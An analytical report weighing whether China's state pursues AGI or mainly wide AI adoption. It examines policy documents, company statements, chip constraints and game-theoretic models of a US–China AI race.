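Other texts support the AGI reading. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the *People's Daily* explained that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (强人工智能) and can apply what it knows to new problems as people do. Chan cites this article for the general-purpose reading, but its reference to strong AI is evidence against that reading. The translators' note also fits poorly with the article it accompanies. Song-Chun Zhu, the scientist interviewed there, says that general AI must handle unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions based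 on its own values, which is much closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot.

The five-year plan is less clear. The sentence after the one that mentions exploring "general AI" deals separately with general-purpose language models, so "general AI" probably means something beyond them. But the translation matters less than the dispute suggests, because even if all these texts mean AGI, their strongest verbs are "attach importance to" and "explore".

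### The Beijing institute and the local programmes

The clearest case of state support for AGI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (北京通用人工智能研究院, or BIGAI). Zhu founded it in 2020 after returning from the University of California, Los Angeles. Jamestown reports that Beijing's Party committee and city government and the science and education ministries supported it, and that Peking and Tsinghua universities are its partners. Its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human. Zhu's method is "small data, big tasks" (小数据,大任务), in which an agent learns much from few examples, guided by built-in values. He is also chief scientist of the Wuhan institute that is building the social simulator.

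BIGAI shows that the Chinese state funds research aimed at AGI. But in January 2025 Zhu was still campaigning for his approach, which he would have had less reason to do if the state had already adopted it as a national programme. He told Yuan that China still had to correct its research directions, create a new organisational model and build strong teams. He also complained that the rush to copy large models had wasted resources.

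The Beijing city government's 2023 measures are the most substantial of the local policies. They came within weeks of the Politburo's statement, which suggests the city was responding to it. Heide describes a "compute partnership" (算力伙伴) in which Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre would combine and subsidise computing power, apparently with priority for developers in Beijing. The city also planned to borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. A separate partnership, with nine initial members, would supply training data.

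Other local programmes look more like attempts to attract business. Anhui province adopted a general AI plan for 2023 to 2025 and co-hosted a national competition in Wuhu with more than 300 teams. Winners could receive financing, and some could get large provincial subsidies if they brought their projects to Anhui. Inner Mongolia held a contest for over 120 companies in Ulanqab, a centre for data storage. In April 2025 Shanghai announced "new generation AGI" tasks in embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. For the first task, it sought humanoid robots, datasets and computing power to train embodied AI.

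These schemes, like other local ones, mostly show how officials responded to a signal from Beijing, in this case the Politburo's praise of general AI. Anhui designed its subsidies to draw projects away from other provinces, whereas a national programme would bring projects together.

### What company leaders say

Company leaders are much more direct. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI" (我们目的地是AGI). Chan collects similar statements from Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, who said in a podcast that the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is, and from Yang Zhilin, who says he named Moonshot after his mission to reach AGI.

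Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further in a speech in autumn 2025. He called AGI a certainty and said AI would move on to artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people and be able to improve itself (自我迭代进化). He expects AI to get there by acting in the real world and learning from the results, which is close to what supporters of embodied AI believe.

Tencent is a less clear example. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, whom it hired from OpenAI, spoke at Tsinghua's AGI-Next summit in early 2026. Chan quotes him arguing that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown that it works. Yao was expressing confidence in catching up, not naming AGI as Tencent's goal.

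Jamestown cites Wu's speech and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model as signs that the "Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". CSET also infers the state's goals from those of companies. Its Wuhan paper says the national government shares DeepSeek's goal of AGI, but the supporting note cites only DeepSeek's description of itself and an earlier CSET paper on Chinese institutions that do AGI research.

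Company leaders also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI. Alibaba sells the computing power that AI developers need, so it gains if customers expect AI to keep improving. Qian writes in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that AGI is partly a business buzzword. She describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. ByteDance and Zhipu sent flowers when it opened.

The leadership knows what these companies are aiming for. In early 2026, weeks after MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Yan Junjie, to a meeting. Yan has spoken publicly about his route to AGI. Beijing evidently accepts such ambitions, but accepting a company's goal takes much less commitment than adopting it as the state's own.

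### Applying the four tests

The evidence partly supports the view that AGI is a stated aim of the Chinese state. BIGAI's purpose is to develop AGI, and the national plan at least mentions exploring ways to reach it.

Neither Jamestown nor CSET identifies a single authority in charge of AGI or a national budget for it, so their evidence does not meet those two tests.

China pools computing power only on a small scale. Beijing's compute partnership was for many developers in one city, and Wuhan's AI computing centre was serving about 300 companies by September 2024. Chan sees no sign that the government is taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, also finds no "whole nation" (举国) effort to centralise resources for AGI.

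Jamestown could reply that these tests are designed to detect a Manhattan Project, which it never claimed to have found. It says explicitly that China pursues AGI as part of ordinary state planning and not as a separate "moonshot". That is a fair answer to the charge that no programme exists, since a government can want something without creating a dedicated project for it. But it leaves a much weaker claim, that the state would like AGI and pays for some of the research. The evidence supports that claim well, but not Jamestown's description of a "single, state-directed project".

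Even if only the weaker claim is true, a national programme could build on BIGAI, the embodied AI centres and the city partnerships, so the leadership could probably start one faster than a government with nothing in place.

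## The view that China is pursuing wide use of AI rather than AGI

Other analysts read the same plans and conclude that Beijing mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued this in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They think only American companies are racing to AGI.

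### The case for adoption as the goal

The argument starts with China's economy. According to The Wire China, the government wants to move away from growth based on cheap exports and expects AI to help. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) lists domestic pressures including four years of falling population, a five-year housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 19 percent. A country with fewer workers would benefit now from robots and software that raise output per worker, whereas AGI might arrive too late or never. But automation could worsen youth unemployment, and the government promises in its five-year plan to monitor AI's effect on jobs.

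The other aim is self-reliance. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS before the plan was adopted in March 2026, Arcesati expected the plan to combine wider use of AI with heavy support for Chinese chips. She writes that China's leaders treat AI as a cure for problems as different as crime, ageing and climate change. This view of AI is ambitious, but it doesn't depend on machines that match people at most cognitive tasks.

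Supporters of this view also note that when Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best Western models in 2024, the Chinese government responded by promoting AI adoption more strongly.

In ChinaTalk's staged debate from early 2025, the believer cites a Bank of China programme to put a trillion yuan into AI over five years. The sceptic replies that this is only $28 billion a year, and that it also covers robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. The sceptic adds that an earlier national "AI megaproject" spent about $300 million, divided among dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry did fund "AGI", in the sceptic's account, it was in the same round as the metaverse, and the projects' target was data centres with 1,024 AI chips, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

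ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. The sceptic's argument about investors has since become weaker. In early 2025 none of the main Chinese start-ups, leaving aside DeepSeek, was valued above $3.3 billion, but by August 2026 investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion.

### What the AI+ plan asks for

The AI+ plan, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The uses it lists include crop breeding, medical diagnosis, elderly care and supervising bids for public contracts.

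The government wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also wants China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035, but has attached no figure to that goal.

The plan doesn't define "penetration". Its 2030 target of 90 percent applies only to devices and agents, though VandeHei reads it as AI in 90 percent of the economy. Sales of phones with AI assistants could therefore bring China much closer to the target without changing how anyone works. Arcesati treats the percentages as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

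Ministries write versions of the plan for their own sectors, and local governments adapt them. The manufacturing version, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), sets goals of 1,000 benchmark companies, three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, and specialised models for every industrial sector. A similar plan for energy sets a goal of five or more specialised models for uses such as running power grids.

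Much of the practical work happens at pilot bases, where companies test AI in one industry and turn the results into standards that others can copy. China has more than 30 national bases, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). At one in Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou plans 20 demonstration projects for industrial software.

The government also gives companies financial reasons to follow its priorities. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because large public contracts in effect require it. Sun concludes that the state shapes companies' incentives without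 telling them which models to build.

### How far adoption has got

Official figures from December 2026 differ widely. The NDRC put AI penetration in key industries above 80 percent, Xinhua reported. An industry ministry official put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30 percent, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both could be right if the NDRC's key industries include fields such as finance and software, or if it counts an industry when only some of its companies use AI. The ministry's figure is easier to interpret because it counts companies, though it might include manufacturers that use only a single chatbot.

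Consumers have taken up AI faster. More than half the population used generative AI by mid-2026, according to a report by an institute under the national internet registry, cited in Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026). Of these users, 76 percent asked it questions, while 32.5 percent, which would be about 230 million people, used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides.

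None of these figures shows that AI has made China more productive. Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better measure than the number of robots installed. Global Times acknowledges that fragmented uses and high installation costs are still holding back adoption.

The official targets are still useful evidence of what Beijing wants. At the annual legislative meetings in March, the NDRC's minister cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The AI+ plan sets no target for how capable Chinese models should become.

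### The 2026 work report and the five-year plan

The premier's annual work report sets the government's tasks for the year. In March, *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li, 2026) promised faster use of AI agents, large-scale commercial use of AI in key sectors and support for open-source developers. It also promised "hyper-scale" computing clusters and national coordination of computing power. Its list of future industries included embodied AI, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces. AGI was absent, as Johanna Costigan noted.

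Li did invoke the whole-nation system, but for "core technologies in key fields", and he did not name AI. If the government were preparing to mobilise for AGI, this would have been an obvious place to hint at it, though the government could also have chosen to keep quiet.

The five-year plan has a clause on exploring paths to general AI, but most of its AI content is about use. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, finds that the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is organised around productive deployment. Many of the new plan's phrases come almost word for word from the AI+ plan. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, calls the new plan's tone "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 leading models on one index at the time.

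The target for total research spending is similarly restrained. Li reported that the new plan aims for growth of at least 7 percent a year, the same as the previous plan. China could still fund an AGI programme under that target, but only by taking money from other research or by increasing spending faster than the minimum.

### Preference or constraint

China's leaders may be pursuing applications because they prefer them to AGI, or because a shortage of compute leaves them little else to pursue. In either case, developers would concentrate on efficient models and the government would promote their use.

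Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing the numbers inside it less precisely. Alibaba's methods can halve that memory without reducing performance, according to Brookings. This would help both developers short of chips and companies trying to run AI on phones and factory machines. Brookings thinks Chinese developers are pursuing such methods out of both necessity and policy.

The difference matters for prediction. If leaders prefer applications, a larger supply of chips would mostly mean more applications. If the shortage is holding them back, they might turn to AGI once it ended. Let q be the probability that constraint is the main cause, and let a and b be the chances of a turn to AGI under preference and constraint respectively. Then

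P(turn to AGI | plentiful chips) = (1 − q) × a + q × b

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 5 percent and b is 50 percent. If the two causes are equally likely, the chance of a turn to AGI is 27.5 percent. If constraint has only a 20 percent chance of being the main cause, the chance of a turn to AGI falls to 14 percent. Someone who looks only at how China behaves during the shortage cannot choose between these forecasts.

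ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that Beijing was already prioritising facial recognition, surveillance, autonomous driving and industrial automation in the late 2010s. The broad American chip controls began only in 2022, so they cannot explain that choice. But AGI seemed remote to most governments in the late 2010s. The shift from research to deployment between the last two five-year plans came after both the controls and the release of ChatGPT, which made deployment far more practical, so either could explain it.

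China's use of the chips it already has is better evidence. In ChinaTalk's debate, the believer says that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get the chips. The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them among small and often underused data centres. The sceptic attributes this to a lack of belief in AGI. Competition between local governments also explains much of the scattering, but a leadership in a hurry to build AGI would have tried harder to stop it.

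After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chipmakers. This is the strongest evidence that China prefers wide use of AI to AGI, because a government that expected AGI within a few years would probably have bought every chip it could. It is weaker evidence about the long run, since leaders planning for AGI in the 2030s might also want a chip supply that Washington cannot cut off. Arcesati sees a compromise in which China uses foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei catches up.

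Other state policies do look like responses to the shortage. Kendra Schaefer argues in the DigiChina forum that export controls pushed Beijing to use its existing hardware more efficiently. She thinks more state support can do little to speed up the engineering of better chips, but the state can directly improve the use of data centres.

Limited chip supply explains Chinese companies' focus on wide use of AI better than preference does. Several of their founders say they want AGI, and the industry's capital spending doubled in 2026 when chips became easier to get. The state's behaviour fits a preference for wide use better, mainly because it limits chip imports. More chips would therefore probably lead first to larger private training runs, and a national programme would still need a political decision. The leaders' preference may also rest on a belief that AGI is far away, so it could change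 if that belief changed, even without more chips.

### Where deployment and AGI research overlap

The state can promote adoption and pursue AGI at the same time. The AI+ plan supports basic theory, new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A cluster that now serves hospitals and factories could train a frontier model next year if its chips are good enough and close enough together. At a December 2026 briefing on AI+, the industry ministry also promised support for brain-inspired AI and for world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave, 24 Chasa reported.

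Some people work on both AGI and the wide use of AI. In October 2026, People's Daily's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) featured Song-Chun Zhu, the founder of BIGAI, as host of a programme about AI+. His role weakens any argument that support for AI+ shows indifference to AGI, though it doesn't show that the government shares Zhu's goal of building AGI.

Beijing's priorities can also change. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new regulations and a licence before releasing it to the public, so the government was willing then to delay adoption for the sake of control. Two years later the government was promoting chatbots across the economy. There was no sign of another change as of November 2026, when NDRC officials said China would deepen AI+ through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

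### What outsiders would notice

ChinaTalk suggests watching for two signs that China is turning to AGI: a radical centralisation of resources by the government or major investors, and a change of tone in public statements. Centralisation would be the more reliable sign, because leaders can control what they say in public.

| Resource | What outsiders would probably notice | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
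| Chips | Cloud customers lose capacity, resale prices jump, or listed companies report unusual transfers | State telecom companies buy gradually, or smugglers supply the chips |
| Staff | Well-known researchers leave several companies at once and stop publishing | The project recruits from state and military laboratories |
| Power | Satellite images show a large new site with substations and cooling equipment | The site looks like the big clusters Beijing has already announced |

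A large AGI project's electricity use would be hard to conceal. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. But satellite images would show only that a data centre exists. To distinguish an AGI project from an ordinary cloud business, outsiders would also need to know who was using the chips.

How strongly a lack of traces counts against a secret programme depends on how visible the programme would be. If an analyst starts with a 20 percent belief that one exists, and it would have a 30 percent chance of leaving visible traces, finding none lowers the estimate only to about 15 percent. If the chance of leaving traces is 90 percent, the estimate falls to about 2 percent. A planning group with a few thousand chips is like the first case, and a project using a large share of the country's best chips is like the second.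 The lack of visible pooling of chips is therefore good evidence that China had no very large programme under way in late 2026, but poor evidence about whether its leaders had decided to start one.

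## The view that American progress would provoke a Chinese AGI programme

Even if China's leaders currently prefer deploying AI widely to building AGI, American progress might change their minds. People who expect this think that American AI systems would first show decisive military or economic value. The leaders would then conclude that they could not tolerate being second, and would use the state's power over companies to pool chips, money and researchers in one effort.

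### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call the mechanism behind this argument a security dilemma. When one state takes a step to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure the step is only protective, so it responds with a step of its own, which alarms the first state. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted to attack.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a data centre that trains a medical model could also train one for cyberattacks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two rivals may disagree about who is ahead.

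The dispute over chips already follows this pattern, and each side can describe its actions as defensive. The United States presents its export controls as protection for its military lead, and China responds by seeking self-reliance. American legislators then treat Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment as a reason for wider controls.

The fear would be greatest if AI threatened China's nuclear deterrent, which depends on enough weapons surviving a first strike to retaliate. Some analysts think very advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop nearly every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods. But Chinese leaders who thought the threat plausible would still have a reason to act, even if they had no interest in AGI for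 its own sake.

### Two forecasts that Beijing would wake up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he expected Beijing to "wake up" to AGI as AI began to automate software engineering, AI revenue grew rapidly and companies built trillion-dollar computing clusters. He expected superintelligence to then produce decades' worth of military research in a few years. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war.

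Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms or finished models. He assumed chips would not hold China back for long. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough, and he expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would.

Some of his warning signs have since appeared, such as rapid growth in AI revenue. But a shortage of chips has limited Chinese companies more than electricity has, and Beijing has not visibly mobilised. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction, that open models would fade, matters for his argument about China because he expected the American lead to depend on keeping secrets, and Chinese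 companies now release capable models of their own. Lawfare noted in 2024 that he was also raising an investment fund based on his thesis.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, has China begin a national AI effort in mid-2026. Export controls have left Chinese companies short of chips, and China's leader commits fully to AI and begins to nationalise AI research because he fears falling further behind. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and most new chips go to a huge site beside a nuclear power station. Chinese agents later steal a leading American model.

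The scenario assumes that Beijing would respond to falling behind without waiting for a battlefield demonstration, and that the state could merge rival companies without disrupting their research too badly. Traders on a small play-money Manifold market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, at one point gave the nationalisation a 9 percent chance, and nothing like it was visible by December 2026.

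The missed date is weak evidence against the mechanism, however. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had progressed at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. At that pace, the conditions the scenario described for mid-2026 would arrive only in early 2027. If Beijing responds to the state of the technology, it could still decide to start a programme. But a forecast whose date can always be moved is hard to disprove, so the lack of a programme will be stronger evidence against the mechanism if it continues after AI passes the scenario's milestones.

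### When a programme would be worth starting

A simple rule shows how American progress could change Beijing's choice. Let p be the chance that a Chinese programme wins, V the value of winning, C the programme's cost, R the expected loss from accidents, and F the value of staying second. Beijing should start a programme if

pV − C − R > F

If p = 0.2, V = 100, C = 10 and R = 5, the left side is 20 − 10 − 5 = 5. If staying second is worth 8, perhaps because Chinese companies can cheaply copy American advances, Beijing does better without a programme. If American dominance would make staying second worth −20, Beijing does better by racing. These numbers are invented to illustrate the logic.

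Only F differs between the two cases. Losing is much worse in the second, though winning is no more attractive or likely, so a government that never wanted AGI might still start a programme to build it.

But the rule gives a programme that tries and loses a value of zero. That is reasonable in the calm case, since a failed race could cost China some of the benefits of following. It is too generous in the case of American dominance, because a failed programme would leave China just as dominated as having no programme. If losing the race is also worth −20, the value of racing becomes

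0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−20) − 10 − 5 = −11

This is still better than −20, so Beijing races. However, an American advance large enough to make second place this unpleasant would probably also make the United States harder to catch. If p fell from 0.2 to 0.05, racing would be worth −29 and Beijing would do better to stay second. With these numbers, it races only if its chance of winning is above 12.5 percent. Beijing is therefore most likely to start a programme after an American advance that is alarming but still looks possible to match.

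China's leaders must also believe that the danger is real. If they are unsure whether they face American dominance or the calm case, then with the same numbers, racing is better than staying second only if they think the chance of dominance is above 25 percent. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. An American breakthrough could supply that evidence, but progress that looks like a series of better chatbots might not.

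An AI that escaped human control could harm China wherever it was built, so staying second is worse if the Americans race recklessly, but a Chinese programme would add to the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms facing a common risk of disaster race perpetually when the risk is low, but not when it is high. If governments behaved similarly, Chinese leaders who took the danger seriously would have another reason to hold back, provided they thought the Americans would too.

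### Should America race?

People who accept much of this reasoning still disagree about what the United States should do. Aschenbrenner concluded that it should race. He thought Washington should plan on facing a full Chinese AGI effort. He also thought a large lead would make AI safer, because American developers could pause for six months to check a dangerous system if they were two years ahead, but not if they were only two months ahead.

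He also considered a treaty unrealistic. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argued, partly because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that secretly built a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, cheating would be far more tempting. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

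Some American leaders share this fear of stopping alone. In an interview quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Vice-President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States should pause if necessary, because China might carry on.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The paper rejects this picture, as does *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which replaces it with a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only out of fear that the other will.

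| What happens | Value to one country in the prisoner's dilemma | Value in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of racing usually do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack a project that was about to leave it defenceless. An AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to override democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore give a state that races alone a value of only 2 in their table.

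With their numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same, which is why they believe imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement. But the result depends heavily on the value of 2 they assign to racing alone. If that value were 9, the country would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back, and above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a country that won alone would be safe afterwards.

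Katzke and Futerman admit that fear of a rival can make racing rational. In their example, the American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it, with results just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would then build it. An agreement helps only if it sufficiently reduces the risk that China will build superintelligence.

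They also think that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. This is one of the weaker parts of their case, because American companies pursue AGI with the same models and data centres that serve paying customers. An inspector would therefore have to look inside ordinary businesses.

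The argument most relevant to Beijing's choice is that American racing can prompt China to race too. Katzke and Futerman point out that if China's leaders have not recognised the significance of superintelligence, the United States has no competitor to outrun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified if the opponent were certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that American behaviour affects what the opponent does. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first, but they warned that it might feel compelled to try if the idea of a race took hold.

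Rendall and colleagues also doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would end well. It requires China not to attack while the United States pulls ahead, and then to accept American terms. It also requires the United States to use its lead to work on safety, and they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in that.

Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about how much American restraint would lower the chance of a Chinese programme. He implies that the effect would be very small, while they think it could be large. Neither side has measured it. But most of the signs that Aschenbrenner expected to alert Beijing, such as automated programming and soaring revenue, come from companies. If he is right about their effect, Washington could not prevent a Chinese programme simply by declining to start its own. It would also have to slow American companies, perhaps under an agreement that slowed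 Chinese ones too.

### What rivals know about each other

The danger of a race also depends on what the competitors know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

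A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The table applies their formulas to two teams with μ = 1.5.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
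|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if its rival is close behind. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. This formula supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead allows caution, but it doesn't show that racing would produce such a lead, because the rival might also speed up.

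Reducing enmity helps in every row. At the lower level of enmity, it is also safer for both teams to know everything than for each to know only its own capability, which reverses the result at the higher level. So exchanging information about AI progress might help the United States and China if they already had some trust, and do harm if they had none.

The model is of little use for predicting whether China would start racing, because every team in it is already competing. The teams also choose their level of safety only once and cannot make an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines AI firms that respond to each other over time, and finds that secrecy can be harmful. A firm that can hide its best systems for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes it more tempting to break a mutual slowdown. The two results are compatible, because ignorance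 may calm competitors who have no agreement, while competitors who have one need to see whether the other side is keeping it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence about how people behave in such a race. Players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers had planned to test for a particular difference between these groups, but the data did not support it. In exploratory analysis, players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead.

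The behaviour of volunteers in a game is weak evidence of how the Politburo would act, and the researchers found this pattern only after their main prediction had failed. Still, it fits the model's prediction that weak teams take more risks. If governments behave the same way, a larger American lead would make American developers more careful and a late Chinese programme more reckless.

### Company progress and a state project

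Beijing might react differently to an American government project than to the same advances by private companies. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a "US National Project" with a "Light-Touch" approach, in which companies lead and the government does little. They rate the risk of war as high for the national project and medium for the light-touch approach. They also list an arms race among the national project's disadvantages, and less international provocation as an advantage of leaving development to companies. The ratings are their own judgements, but there is good reason for the difference, because a government project to dominate a technology reveals an intention that a company's new product does not.

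If the US government moved the leading American researchers and their best systems into a classified programme, Beijing would also have to guess at their progress, and cautious officials tend to plan for the worst.

Chinese leaders might see little difference between an American company's breakthrough and the US government's. American AI companies work with the military, and some of their leaders talk about AI in terms of national power. Katzke and Futerman point to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which proposes that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

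Washington has sent mixed signals. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has also allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently treated AI as a race. The United States has also not launched the Manhattan Project for AGI that a congressional commission proposed in 2024. The lack of a visible Chinese programme by late 2026 is therefore some evidence that progress by American companies had not been enough to provoke one, but it is much weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American state project.

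## The view that China would follow, bargain or obstruct instead

A national AGI programme would be an expensive response to American progress, and Beijing has at least three alternatives. It could follow, letting American companies pay for a discovery and then reproducing it soon afterwards at lower cost. It could bargain with Washington over limits and warnings. Or it could obstruct American work by withholding materials or, in the extreme case, by sabotage. Any of these could make second place easier for China to accept, and so weaken the case for a national programme.

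### How a follower saves money

Much research spending goes to ideas that fail. If a laboratory tests ten ideas at $50 million each and one works, the discovery has cost $500 million, but a rival that learns which idea worked can repeat it for about $50 million. Chinese developers have several ways to learn which ideas worked, or to make up for what they lack.

| Route | What the follower gains | What limits it |
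|---|---|---|
| Published research | The method | American companies can stop publishing |
| Hiring | Practical knowledge, including what failed | Most leading Chinese-born researchers in America stay there |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's answers | The follower needs access to the model |
| Theft | Secret methods or a finished model | Security, and the chips needed to run the model |
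| Rented compute | Chips that China cannot import | American licensing rules |

Theft is the hardest of China's possible responses to judge. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has some form of access to them. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show that China has stolen a finished model, because a spy might learn only a training method.

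On 16 November 2026, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from remotely renting advanced chips in other countries. Its new rule would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to hold American licences to supply customers with these chips, Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reported. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

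### What is known about distillation

A developer distils a rival's model by sending it many questions, saving the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* adds that the model often told users it was ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the web contains a great deal of text that ChatGPT wrote, and a model trained on it could pick up the name. In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but said that the web pages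 in its training data included answers from OpenAI's models.

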